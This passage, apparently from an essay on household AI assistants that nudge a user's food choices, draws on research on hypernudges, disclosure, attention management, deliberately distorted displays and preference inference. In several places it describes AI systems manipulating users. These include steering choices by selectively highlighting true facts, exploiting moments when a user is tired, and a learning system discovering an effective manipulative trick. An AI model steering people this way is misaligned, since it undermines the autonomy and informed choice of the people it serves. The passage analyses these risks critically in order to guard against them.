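However, people who reason well can still be manipulated. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks at the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, near the tills. Customers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough, and the grocer profits because he can count on this. They can still reason, but he has a good deal of control over them. A seller could use a resource-rational model of Ana in the same way. So resource rationality answers much of the objection based on her own reasons,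 but it does not protect her independence.

### Steering that is personal and constantly updated

Some arrangement of Ana's food is unavoidable, as defenders of nudging often reply, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to control what she takes. Suppose there are six packets, and she takes the nearest one 40% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. If the robot shuffles them every evening, she takes each packet about 17% of the time in the long run. If it always puts the same packet nearest, she takes that one 40% of the time. Position influences her equally in both cases, but the robot chooses which packet gets the advantage only in the second case.

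Levy would not be satisfied with shuffling, because a person steered by chance isn't governing herself either. It also seems perverse for a robot to shuffle the packets when it has data showing that Ana usually takes the nearest one and that one of them will make her ill. Once an assistant can predict the effects of its arrangements, its designers are partly responsible for those effects, even if they program it to ignore the predictions. The unavoidability reply therefore excuses a shopkeeper who has never thought about the order of the shelves, but the designers of such an assistant need to justify the aim it pursues.

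In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) describes how much stronger such steering can become. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with a navigation app that gives each driver different advice and works out a new route from the car's current position if the driver ignores it. Yeung calls the app's kind of influence a hypernudge. It adjusts the choice environment in response to what the person does, returns data to the company, which may use it for other purposes, and takes account of trends across the whole population. One system can also steer millions of people at once.

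A household robot could do all of this and move objects as well. If Ana ignores the fruit on Monday, it could try a different place on Tuesday and a different time on Wednesday. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, model such a system as an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

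In the formula, s is the current situation, a is an action such as putting a bowl on the table, and s′ is a possible result, which includes what the person does. P is the probability of that result, and U is its value to the agent by the measure its designers chose. Under this formula, raising P by informing Ana counts the same as raising it by catching her when she is tired. Burr and colleagues point out that a learning system can discover a highly effective trick and keep using it, although nobody designed it to.

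Constant updating also weakens a safeguard proposed by Bovens, that people should be able to detect each particular nudge if they look for it, even if no sign points it out. He uses this to explain why people accept a rearranged cafeteria but not subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters, though a government could announce its use of either. A watchful customer can spot each nudge in the cafeteria, but nobody can spot a particular subliminal image without special equipment. Ana can see where the biscuits are tonight, but not which other arrangements the robot considered, or that it chose this one because she had slept badly. If every household gets a different arrangement, her neighbours can't help her notice a pattern either.

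Yeung doubts that notice and consent can solve the problem. She cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person meets online would take 244 hours a year. A notice about a system that changes constantly is either too long to read or too vague to be informative. She also argues that consent to share data doesn't include consent to be deceived. A cafeteria sign that explains why the healthy food is more prominent may be enough, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. Ana can't easily eat elsewhere, so she needs more than a sign.

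### Sorting the assistant's tools

If deliberation is what matters, we can judge each change by whether it helps Ana find and compare reasons or settles her choice without her weighing them, since the same tool can do either.

| Tool | Helps her deliberate | Takes the place of deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of information | All the labels become easier to read | Only labels that favour one choice become easier to read |
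| Default | She treats it as advice and can check it | She accepts it because she has no time to look |
| Display | The figures are in units she understands | Colour or movement draws her eye to one packet |
| Menu | The robot leaves out dishes she has ruled out | It leaves out dishes she might have chosen |
| Rewards | She knows what the robot offers and weighs it | The robot withholds help she depends on until she agrees |
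| Physical layout | Things are where she would look for them | She takes whatever is nearest without considering it |

A robot can control someone's choice by selecting which true information to make easier to find, even though this looks like the safest tool. Suppose an apple is worth 1 point to Ana. A biscuit gains 4 points for taste and 2 for price but loses 9 for sugar, so it is worth −3. She has time to read only two of these three facts and assumes that the third makes no difference. If the robot puts taste and price in large type, she values the biscuit at 6 and takes it. If it puts taste and sugar in large type, she values the biscuit at −5 and takes the apple. Everything she reads is true and she reasons correctly from it, but the robot has determined what she chooses.

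An honest robot also has to choose which facts to show in large type, because space is limited. It could choose the facts that would most improve her decision on average, whichever option they favour, and tell her that this is how it chooses. The calculated nudges described earlier can work this way if they are designed to improve the quality of her choice, but not if they are designed to produce a particular action.

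The high shelf is a hard case for the opposite reason. It makes biscuits harder to get, which seems more intrusive than putting fruit in front. Yet Ana would recognize the extra effort as a good reason not to fetch a biscuit. She weighs it much as she would a small tax, so her reasoning is intact. The objection is that somebody else imposed the effort. Defenders of the own-reasons account should therefore worry more about the position of the fruit, and defenders of the other two accounts should worry more about the shelf.

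A default that replaces deliberation about one choice can make room for deliberation about another. In the laboratory study by Altmann and colleagues, a good default in one task left people with more attention for a second. If Ana doesn't mind which soup she has but cares a great deal about the letter she is writing, having the soup chosen by default may help her spend the evening as she wants. Nobody can deliberate about everything, so whether Ana decides which choices to hand over is a better test of her autonomy than whether she examines every choice.

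The reason a person needs steering also matters. Bovens is less concerned about nudges that correct for ignorance, inertia, weakness of will or reluctance to think about an unpleasant subject, since these bring people closer to what they already want. He is more concerned when the case for a nudge is statistical: most people like Ana regret a certain choice, but she is confident that she will not, and she may be right. He is also more concerned when a nudge benefits society at her expense. An assistant that learns from thousands of households will constantly meet the statistical case. Its prediction about people like Ana gives it good reason to tell her the figures, but little reason to act as if she had already accepted them.

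### Robots and people who depend on them

In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin discussed whether companion robots should be permitted to steer their users towards being more ethical. They used John Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate what such a robot might encourage. For instance, it might prompt its owner to share food with a visitor. That could be good, but this is the kind of nudge that worries Bovens, because the owner may bear the burden of an aim she does not share. She would at least need to know that her robot nudges her towards such aims.

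A robot's body adds social pressure that a screen mostly lacks. In the candy experiment described earlier, some participants' comments suggested that they were responding to the arm rather than the candy. If Ana's robot stands beside the fruit bowl, she may take an apple out of politeness. Designers could avoid some of this pressure by having the robot arrange the food and leave before she chooses.

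A nudge can become a restriction for someone who depends on the robot. Moving the biscuits to a high shelf is a nudge for someone who can climb on a stool, but it removes the option for a person in a wheelchair unless the robot fetches them whenever she asks. Even then, she may feel that she is asking permission. A nudge is usually required to be easy to avoid, but whether it is depends on the person's body and can change from one month to the next, for instance if she injures her hip. A robot that assists disabled people would need to check, for each change it makes, whether the person can undo it alone.

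Dependent people may also have had no say in getting the robot. Bovens sees little to object to when someone chooses a partner who nudges them, or takes a job at a company that openly does so. If Ana bought the robot and knew how it worked, her position is similar. But if her daughter bought it, or a care home supplies it to every resident, someone else gave the consent. Ana may also be unable to give up the robot, because it helps her out of bed as well as hiding the biscuits. People in this position have the most to gain from an assistant but are the least able to refuse its influence, so they should be able to switch off all rearrangement without losing any of the physical help.

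### How people expect to feel, and what disclosure does

Wachner and colleagues ran three online studies of how people expect nudges to affect their sense of autonomy. In the first, 455 participants imagined moving into a flat and choosing among 14 environmentally friendly extras, each adding $2 to $10 to the monthly rent. One group saw a form with every extra already ticked. Another saw an appeal to think of the environment and select as many as possible, and a third saw only the list. The researchers then explained the technique and asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how autonomous they would feel about their choice.

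The second study, with 601 participants, offered a choice between conventional electricity and a more expensive mix that was half green. It added a group who read that most tenants chose the green option (a social norm nudge). The third study, with 750 participants, tested whether the explanation had a different effect when it said that people usually do not notice nudges.

| Expected autonomy, from 1 to 5 | No influence | Direct appeal | Default | Social norm |
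|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.36 | – |
| Study 2 | 3.72 | 3.74 | 3.31 | 3.88 |
| Study 3, with the statement | 3.65 | – | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| Study 3, without the statement | 3.65 | – | 3.48 | 3.94 |

People consistently expected defaults to reduce their autonomy, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points when they read the full explanation. They did not expect this of social norms or direct appeals. They also felt more pressure from the default and expected to be less satisfied with their choice. In the first study, they rated the pressure at 50 out of 100, compared with 38 for the appeal and 23 for the plain list. This supports assessing each of the assistant's tools separately instead of asking whether people accept nudges in general.

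Wachner and colleagues conclude that people's negative expectations come mainly from being told that nudges go unnoticed. The third study supports this only weakly. Without that statement, the default group no longer scored significantly below the group with no influence. But the two default groups did not differ significantly from each other (3.22 and 3.48), and they reported almost the same pressure. Even without the statement, people expected to be less satisfied with a choice made under the default than with one made freely.

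Participants never made a choice, so they couldn't find out how easy it was to untick a box. They also rated how autonomous they would feel, which Wachner and colleagues distinguish from how autonomous they would be. A manipulation that nobody noticed could score well on such a scale. The results are therefore more useful for predicting which robots people will accept than for deciding which ones respect their autonomy.

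Experiments on disclosure give some reason to doubt that nudges must be secret to work. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people about the default in a hypothetical form on end-of-life medical care, either before or after they filled it in. Those who learned of it afterwards could revise their answers, and the default still had an effect. Other studies also suggest that nudges can work when disclosed, which counts against the claim that they work best when hidden. But most of this research tested defaults online, with little at stake, and a few research teams produced much of it. Journals may also have been more likely to publish favourable results.

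Researchers could also test whether people keep a disclosed default because they take it as advice or because changing it takes effort. They could make the default trivially easy to change and vary how much people trust whoever set it.

### Design rules

Anyone who thinks autonomy means having options should insist that the robot's changes be easy to reverse. Ana should be able to get the biscuits, restore yesterday's layout or switch off rearrangement with one short request, and she should not have to repeat it the next day. What counts as easy has to depend on her strength and reach. If she has set a delay for herself, as in the self-nudges described earlier, the robot should keep to it and not lengthen it.

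People who care about acting on their own reasons have the strongest grounds for demanding to be told about a nudge. Being able to reverse the robot's change easily is no substitute for being told. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people may be able to resist a nudge easily without being able to see it. For example, Ana might take a biscuit whenever she likes and still not know that the robot put the fruit in front to discourage her.

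But telling Ana about every change takes up the attention the robot is meant to save. If it makes 30 changes a day and spends ten seconds announcing each one, she listens to announcements for about 30 hours a year. It would be better to explain its general policy once, tell her when that policy changes, and keep a list of individual changes with the reason for each. She could then ask why the biscuits have moved and get a specific answer. The robot should also avoid changes that would stop working if she knew the reason, such as the blue bowl.

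Consent matters on all three accounts, but it matters most for independence. It should cover specific kinds of influence, since agreeing to let a robot tidy the kitchen is different from agreeing to let it change one's diet. It should also expire, so that the robot has to ask again after a few months. If a person has dementia or did not choose the robot, a relative's signature may be necessary for practical reasons, but it doesn't give the person control over the robot's influence. In such cases the robot should steer the person's choices less and leave more of the food within reach.

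Independence also requires that the user choose the robot's objective. Ana could tell the robot to help her eat less sugar, to save her time, or to make choosing easier without favouring any food. She also needs to be able to change the objective later, and some assurance that nobody else can change it. If an update would give any weight to the maker's sales, the robot should keep its old objective until she agrees to the new one, and keep helping her if she refuses.

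## Whether an assistant should show people fewer facts or options

Even a robot that pursues exactly the objective Ana gave it must decide how much to show her. One view is that it should show her everything, because she can ignore what she doesn't need. The opposing view is that sorting through information uses up her limited attention, so each unnecessary fact makes her more likely to miss a useful one.

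### Weighing a fact against the time it takes to read

In the early 1990s, flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on screens crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages. If an engine seemed to fail while it was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to shut it down. Letting it fire could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping it too soon could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), Horvitz and Barry describe Vista, a system they helped build to control what the screens showed.

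Their method assumes that the computer already has every reading. It predicts what an expert would do after seeing the current display, and what the same expert would do after also seeing one more item, e. In simplified notation:

net value of showing e = U[A(E + e), t(E + e)] − U[A(E), t(E)]

E is the information already on the display, A(E) is the action the expert would choose based on it, and t(E) is the time the expert takes to read it. U is the expected value of taking that action after that delay, given all the readings the computer has.

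Suppose that letting the engine run is worth 100 points if it is sound and 0 if it is failing, and that stopping it is worth 60 either way. Each second the engineer spends reading takes 2 points off the value of her choice. From the display, she would estimate a 20% chance of failure and let the engine run. But the computer also has a pressure trend that raises the chance to 70%, which lowers the expected value of running to 30. If she can read the trend in 5 seconds, showing it gains (60 − 10) − 30 = 20 points. If the trend is in a table that takes her 20 seconds to read, the change is (60 − 40) − 30 = −10 points.

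The computer should still warn her in that case, but in a quicker way. Vista did this by listing the likely faults in order of probability and the possible actions in order of expected value.

The formula gives no value to a fact that would not change the action. If a reading raises the chance of failure from 20% to 30%, running the engine is still worth 70 and stopping it 60, so showing the reading would only cause delay. Leaving it out makes sense when the engineer has only seconds to decide, as long as the computer is right. An engineer who suspects that the computer is wrong needs the omitted readings to check it.

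Horvitz and Barry were cautious about hiding information permanently. Vista kept each engine's panel in the same place and expanded it when its details mattered, and engineers could open any other data themselves. In a prototype of the next version, the computer coloured the most valuable readings instead of removing the rest, much like the highlighting in the prize-basket experiments described earlier. Engineers and trainees were enthusiastic, but Horvitz and Barry do not report whether anyone made better decisions.

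They also extended the formula to people who are not experts, by replacing A(E) with the probability that the person takes each possible action. To estimate these probabilities, instructors took the expert model of the engine and deleted the distinctions that trainees would not know about, which took a lot of work. Finding the best display is also hard because 30 readings allow over a billion combinations, so in practice a program has to assess readings singly or in groups.

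In both versions, the delay depends on everything on the screen, so Horvitz and Barry assume that people spend time on every item, even those they skip. Economists who study the same question usually assume that people can skip an item without spending time on it.

### When a well-meaning adviser should hold something back

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) add an adviser to the theory of rational inattention described earlier. The adviser decides what information to make available, and wants the person to decide well but does not count the effort this takes. They prove that full disclosure is best in every such situation if and only if there is a single issue.

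When a person faces a single yes-or-no question, all information helps her distinguish between the two answers. She may learn less than the adviser would like, but she cannot learn about the wrong thing, so the adviser gains nothing by withholding information. If the decision involves several issues, however, she may spend her effort on one that matters less.

Suppose Ana is choosing between her usual soup and a new one. The new soup is worth 20 points more to her if it is low in salt and 20 less if it is high. It is also worth 12 more if it is mild and 12 less if it is spicy. All four combinations are equally likely, so on average the soups are equally good. The spice rating is in large print and takes 1 point of effort to read. The salt content is in small print and takes 6.

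| What Ana reads | Average gain from a better soup | Effort | Gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spice | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Salt | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Reading both the spice rating and the salt content improves a person's choice of soup no more than reading the salt content alone, because salt matters more and always determines which soup is better for her. If the robot shows her everything, she reads only the spice rating. If it hides the rating, she reads the salt content instead, and the average gain from a better soup rises from 6 to 10.

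A robot that cares only about the quality of Ana's supper should therefore cover the rating. But this leaves her with 4 points instead of 5 by her own measure, because she gains 4 points from the better soup and loses 5 from the extra work. Whether hiding the rating helps her depends on whether she counts the effort. A doctor might reasonably ignore the effort when the decision concerns a dangerous drug, since a patient shouldn't take the wrong drug just because they were reluctant to read. For an ordinary supper, there seems to be little reason for the robot to overrule her.

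In court, for example, a judge may keep some evidence from a jury. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), a companion paper, cites research with examples in which excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors, because jurors have limited attention for the evidence that remains.

The companion paper also works out what to withhold in one example. A student is preparing for an exam in which the answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). He can give any number in between, and he loses the square of his distance from the right answer. The effort of learning grows with a number κ. He pays attention to the difference between two messages only if:

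change in his answer ≥ √κ × change in his beliefs

Learning that a statement is true rather than false moves his answer by 2. Learning that it is true rather than uncertain changes his beliefs just as much but moves his answer by only 1. He therefore ignores the finer distinction once κ passes 0.5, and the coarser one once κ passes 2. If all three answers are equally common, the teacher's best policy is as follows.

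| Effort of learning (κ) | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Reveal every answer |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Present some true and false statements as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Present all the uncertain statements as false (or all as true) |
| 1.5 to 2 | Present some uncertain statements as true and the rest as false |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps, because the student ignores it all |

The student knows the teacher's policy and understands that "false" may mean "false or uncertain", so the teacher isn't deceiving him. But the policy changes abruptly at 0.86, from playing down definite answers to exaggerating uncertain ones. A teacher who slightly misjudges how hard the student finds the work could simplify it in the wrong direction.

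How much an assistant should show also depends on what takes the person effort. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the effort is in learning about the world. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, assume instead that it is in understanding what the adviser has said. According to the summary of their result in UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a well-meaning adviser should then say only what to do when the right choice is clear, and give full information when it is not. The person then pays closer attention to the less clear cases and decides better overall. A robot could easily do this by saying "not this one" about a soup with a whole day's salt in it, and showing Ana the figures for soups where the choice is less clear.

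### When ignoring a fact takes effort

A robot that counts Ana's effort as she does has a simple argument for showing her everything. Let D be the facts on display and r the ones she reads:

her result = max over r within D of [quality of choice(r) − effort(r)]

Adding a fact to D gives her another fact she may read and removes none, so the maximum value she can achieve cannot fall. If the robot has the same objective as she does, it should hide nothing from her.

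But the argument assumes that her effort depends only on what she reads. Suppose the screen also shows 50 figures she has no use for, and each makes the spice rating 0.1 points harder to find. Finding and reading the rating now takes 6 points of effort instead of 1, which cancels the whole gain of 6. A robot that shares her objective should then remove the 50 figures or put them on a second page.

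The argument also assumes that she picks the right things to read. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2020) tested a similar assumption by asking how much people would pay for help with their attention. The help was a planning tool in one experiment, reminders in another and an easier version of a demanding task in a third. People offered more for help when accuracy earned them more money, as the theory predicts, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged what the help was worth. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the error. So if Ana says that she doesn't mind a crowded screen, the robot has some reason to check how well she manages with it.

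Companies can exploit the effort of sorting through information without hiding any of it. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) finds, in a model, that sellers who must tell the truth can still keep buyers from noticing facts that would put them off, because other messages crowd those facts out. In *Strategic Obfuscation* (2025), Linhares and Monte let a firm choose how hard its product information is to process. The firm may want customers to learn just enough to keep buying while still making mistakes. They use the model to explain fine print and hidden add-ons. A rule that a robot must disclose everything would not protect Ana from a maker that wanted to sell her soup, since the maker could comply by providing a very long list.

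### Displays that are wrong on purpose

An assistant can also alter a fact so that the person draws the right conclusion from it. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built a system for people who misread what they see. The system forms its own belief about the situation, predicts what the user would believe after seeing each possible display, and picks the display that brings the two beliefs closest together:

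õ = argmin D_KL( b(s) ‖ b_H(s | õ) )

Here s is the true situation, b is the system's belief about it, and b_H is the system's prediction of the user's belief after seeing display õ. D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If a pilot always perceives half the tilt a gauge shows, and the craft is tilted 10 degrees, the gauge should show 20 degrees.

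The system has to learn how the user misreads things. After each task, it finds out what the user was trying to do, then looks for the pattern of mistaken beliefs that would make their actions sensible. While it is helping, it tries to give the user an accurate picture and leaves the decision to them, so it doesn't need to know their goal. This is a considerable advantage over a robot that has to know the goal, such as what Ana wants for supper.

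Twelve people tried the system on four tasks.

| Task | What the system did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a handwritten digit, seeing one row of pixels at a time | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% correct on average, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Steer a car on a delayed video feed | Showed a predicted picture of the present moment | Significantly better driving |
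| Find the way across a grid from descriptions of nearby objects | Mentioned distinctive objects that were on the user's map | Users reached the goal significantly faster |
| Keep a lunar lander level | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Significantly less tilt |

In the lander and grid experiments, users always did the assisted rounds last, so they may have improved with practice. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance jumped when the help began. They also could not see what users believed, so they do not know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. They could check this only with simulated users, in a simulated house where the system mentioned landmarks such as a shower or gym equipment instead of walls and floors. The simulated users held more accurate beliefs about where they were and reached their goal every time, instead of 73% of the time.

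When an assistant selects which pixels or landmarks to show, everything the user sees is true. The lander's tilt indicator, however, gives a false reading. It may be dishonest, but the pilot ends up believing the truth, whereas an accurate gauge would have misled them. If honesty means trying to give people true beliefs, the false gauge does better than the accurate one.

However, people do more with a reading than form a belief at that moment. Suppose Ana underestimates how much salt she eats, and the robot displays 3 grams as 6 so that she takes her intake seriously. If she repeats the figure to her doctor, she tells the doctor something false. She also can't check the robot's work. In the driving task, the system showed a picture of the road before any camera had recorded it, and its predictions were sometimes wrong.

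Telling a user about the distortion may also undo its effect. If the pilot learns that the gauge doubles every angle, he halves the 20 degrees it shows, perceives half of what is left, and believes that the craft is tilted by 5 degrees instead of the true 10. This makes it hard for a robot to use a distorted display and still tell its user about the distortion, as an honest robot should. Reddy and colleagues found that adapting to the system tended to improve people's performance, but they did not test what happens when people learn exactly what the system changes.

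A sensible compromise is for the robot to exaggerate the picture but show the accurate number. It could draw Ana's salt intake as a bar that grows faster near her limit, print the true number of grams beside it, and tell her that it drew the bar this way to get her attention. Car makers similarly engrave wing mirrors with a warning that objects may be closer than they appear.

### Shorter menus

Hiding a dish affects Ana's choice more than hiding a fact about it, because she may never choose a dish she doesn't know is there. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) study which options a planner should offer to people who choose imperfectly. If people always chose what was best for them, the planner should offer every option. If their choices had nothing to do with their preferences, the planner should offer only the option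 with the highest average value.

Between these extremes, the planner has to account for both how often people choose badly and how much they lose when they do. Suppose that on half of all days soup is worth 10 points to Ana and stew 4, and on the other days these values are swapped. Fish is always worth 1. With probability α she picks the best dish on offer, and otherwise she picks at random.

| Menu | Average value |
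|---|---|
| Soup only | 7 |
| Soup, stew and fish | 5 + 5α |
| Soup and stew | 7 + 3α |

The full menu beats soup alone only if α is above 0.4, but the menu without fish does at least as well as either. Leaving out fish is safe because it is the worst dish every day. In the model of choice that Manski and Sheshinski use, removing an option always helps people for whom it is the worst, but it may help or harm people for whom it is in the middle. If soup and stew were instead worth 10 points on their good days and 0 on other days, and fish were always worth 9, fish would never be the best dish, but removing it would still lower Ana's average because a random pick would be worth 5 points instead of about 6.3.

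Manski and Sheshinski also show that a better chooser does not always need a longer menu. In their example, three shops stand along a line at positions 0.5, 1 and 1.6, and three customers live at −0.5, 1 and 2. The value of a shop to a customer is minus the square of the distance between them. Customers choose shop i with probability:

P(i) = e^(q × u(i)) / Σ e^(q × u(c))

u(i) is the value of shop i to the customer, and the sum runs over all the shops c that the planner allows. When q is 0, customers choose at random, and as q grows they become more likely to pick the best shop. For these positions, the formula gives the following results.

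| How well people choose (q) | Shops the planner should allow |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.16 | The middle one |
| 0.16 to 0.28 | Those at 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.28 to 2.4 | The two outer ones |
| Above 2.4 | All three |

Manski and Sheshinski report different switching points, but they also find that one menu can become better than another and then worse again as q rises. When people choose almost at random, the best menu has only the middle shop, which is not terribly far from anyone. As people choose more accurately, the best menu leaves out the middle shop, because the outer customers can easily tell a near shop from a far one but would often pick the middle shop by mistake. The best menu includes it again once people choose well enough to benefit from it. This suggests that a robot's short menu should contain dishes that differ clearly from one another, not just the few with the highest average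 scores.

The planner rarely knows q or people's preferences. Suppose each of two treatments would work for half of all patients, but nobody knows which patients. If patients choose for themselves, anywhere from none to all of them could get a treatment that works. Manski and Sheshinski therefore criticize economists who claim to know the best paternalistic policy, and they want researchers to treat the planner as boundedly rational too.

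Their model leaves out the effort of choosing, which would favour shorter menus, although they think it plausible that people judge options less accurately when there are more of them. The model also lets the planner remove an option completely, but Ana's robot can leave eight dishes in the cupboard and tell her that they are there. If it wrongly leaves out the one she wants, she loses only the time it takes to ask for it. This is the best reason to let a robot shorten menus on evidence too weak to justify banning an option.

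### Measuring whether less is more

The number of facts on a screen is a poor measure of how much a person can learn from it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* uses a measure called usable information, which depends on who is looking. It compares how well an observer predicts something with and without the text in question:

usable information = average of log₂(probability with the text) − log₂(probability without it)

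The information a person can use from a label can be measured by how much the label raises the probability they assign to the right answer. Suppose Ana has to say which of two soups has less salt. She assigns the right answer a probability of 50% without a label and 80% with a short label, so the short label gives her log₂(0.8) − log₂(0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits of usable information. If a longer label with more facts raises the probability only to 70%, it gives her about 0.49 bits.

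Text can also become more useful to a machine without becoming more useful to people. Across more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, the information an AI agent could use to decide whether to select a product rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study found little or no change for human readers. Designers who test a display only on an AI model may therefore learn little about how well it works for Ana.

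Researchers also can't learn enough from her choices alone. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive.

An experiment could give people the same food choices on one of five screens:

- every fact in the same size of type;
- every fact, with the most useful ones highlighted;
- only the most useful facts, with the rest one tap away;
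- only the most useful facts;
- a plain recommendation.

Researchers would score each choice against goals the participant had stated beforehand. They would also time each choice, track where participants looked, and give them a simultaneous second task to measure any attention the screen saved. Afterwards, they would ask participants how much salt they thought the food contained, to collect the evidence about beliefs that Reddy and colleagues lacked.

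If people can ignore facts they don't need, those shown every fact should rarely look at the useless ones and should do as well on the second task as those shown only a few. If they can't, they will look at the useless facts and should do worse on the second task than if those facts were hidden until they tapped to see them. According to the theory of attention management, when a food has several important qualities, hiding a minor fact that is easy to understand should improve people's choices but make them work harder. The researchers would then have to ask participants whether the better choice was worth the extra effort.

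## Whether an assistant can know what a person wants

Experimenters can ask participants about their goals before a session, but a household robot has to learn much of what a person wants by watching them. The same choice can have several causes. If someone leaves a packet of food on the counter, they may dislike the food, they may not have noticed it, or they may have felt that finding out about it would take too much effort.

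### Two readings of one choice

Suppose two packets of crackers are on the counter, one salty and one low in salt, with the salt content in small print. Ana takes the nearer packet, which is the salty one. One possible explanation is that she wants less salt but doesn't know which packet is which. The low-salt crackers are worth 3 points more to her, so reading the labels would gain her 1.5 points on average, but it would take 5 points of effort. Another possible explanation is that she recognizes the salty crackers and likes them better. Both explanations predict the choice she made.

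The robot can test whether Ana wants less salt or likes salty crackers by showing the salt content in large type, which cuts the effort of comparing packets to 1 point. She should now compare them and take the less salty one if she wants less salt, and stay with the salty crackers if she likes salt. Even if she switches, she may prefer salty crackers and have been frightened by the large figures into a choice she will regret.

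Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone can never rule out such alternatives. They divide an account of a person into two parts. The reward function R says how good each action is for her in each situation, and the planner p turns R into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. An account fits if:

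p(R) = π

Here π is the person's policy, a complete list of what she does in every situation. The proof assumes that the robot already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. Even then, for any R there is a planner that produces π from it. One example is a planner that produces π regardless of R.

Scientists often deal with an excess of theories by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write out the account. They find that three absurd accounts are about as short as any that fit:

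- Ana wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does;
- at each moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds;
- at each moment she wants to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For instance, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of that difference. This is an argument, not a proof, but Armstrong and Mindermann do prove that simplicity cannot rule out a reversed version of the realistic account, in which all of Ana's values are reversed and her planner pursues the worst outcome by those values. Reversing both her values and her planner takes very little extra code in any reasonable programming language.

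A robot that accepted the reversed account would try to make Ana miserable. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, called normative assumptions. One might be that if Ana says in a calm moment that she wants less salt, she usually means it. A designer has to choose such assumptions, because no amount of data about Ana's choices can determine them.

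### Adding a model of mental limits

Resource rationality is one such assumption. If people make nearly the best use of their limited attention and memory, Ana cannot reliably pursue the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this assumption could help in theory, but think using it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the assumption treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. This objection is weaker when researchers can measure a limit directly, for example by timing how long Ana takes to read a label.

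*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) shows how an assistant could infer a person's memory limit from her actions. A simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze. She sees an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom and has to remember it, then turn towards whichever end of the corridor is marked with the same object. At every step, she forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ.

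Users with different limits behave differently, even though they all do the best they can. If θ is 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the right end. If θ is 0.4, she stays to collect more sightings, because after three steps she remembers a single sighting with a probability of only 0.6³ ≈ 0.22, but at least one of four equally old sightings with a probability of 0.62. If θ is 0.7, she sets off, forgets the object on the way and goes back to check. If θ is 1, she guesses without looking, because looking would waste time.

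The assistant considers 11 possible values of θ. After every step, it gives more weight to the values that would make the user's last action likely. Some limits were hard to tell apart at first. In one run, the assistant wavered between 0.4 and the incorrect 0.6 before settling on 0.4. On average, its error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100 steps.

Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant either remind the user what she had seen, for a small penalty, or tell her where to go, for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, to give moderately forgetful ones more reminders and directions, and to rely on directions for those who would forget a reminder immediately. It usually helped just before the turn.

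All the users were simulated, and their memories worked in the way the assistant assumed. The assistant also knew which end of the corridor the user was trying to reach, so it only had to infer her memory. In a kitchen, an assistant cannot be certain of a person's goal or of how her memory works. If Ana walks to the pantry, comes back and sets off again, she may have forgotten the soup or changed her mind about having it.

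### Rejected proposals as evidence

An assistant that makes suggestions can learn from how people respond to them. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that suggests actions and infers the person's goals and biases together from what she does next. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of goods, it did better than both an assistant that ignored biases and assistants that first learned the person's goals and then took over her decisions. De Peuter and Kaski point out that an assistant that takes over must be more cautious when unsure of the goals, because nobody is there to reject its mistakes.

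However, a person may reject a good suggestion because it is too much work to judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this with a formula for the probability that she accepts:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and it equals a half when x is 0. ΔV is how much better the proposal is for her than the present state, and d is how far the proposal is from that state. The function g describes how quickly proposals become harder to judge as d increases, ρ is how strongly this difficulty deters her, and κ is how decisively she responds.

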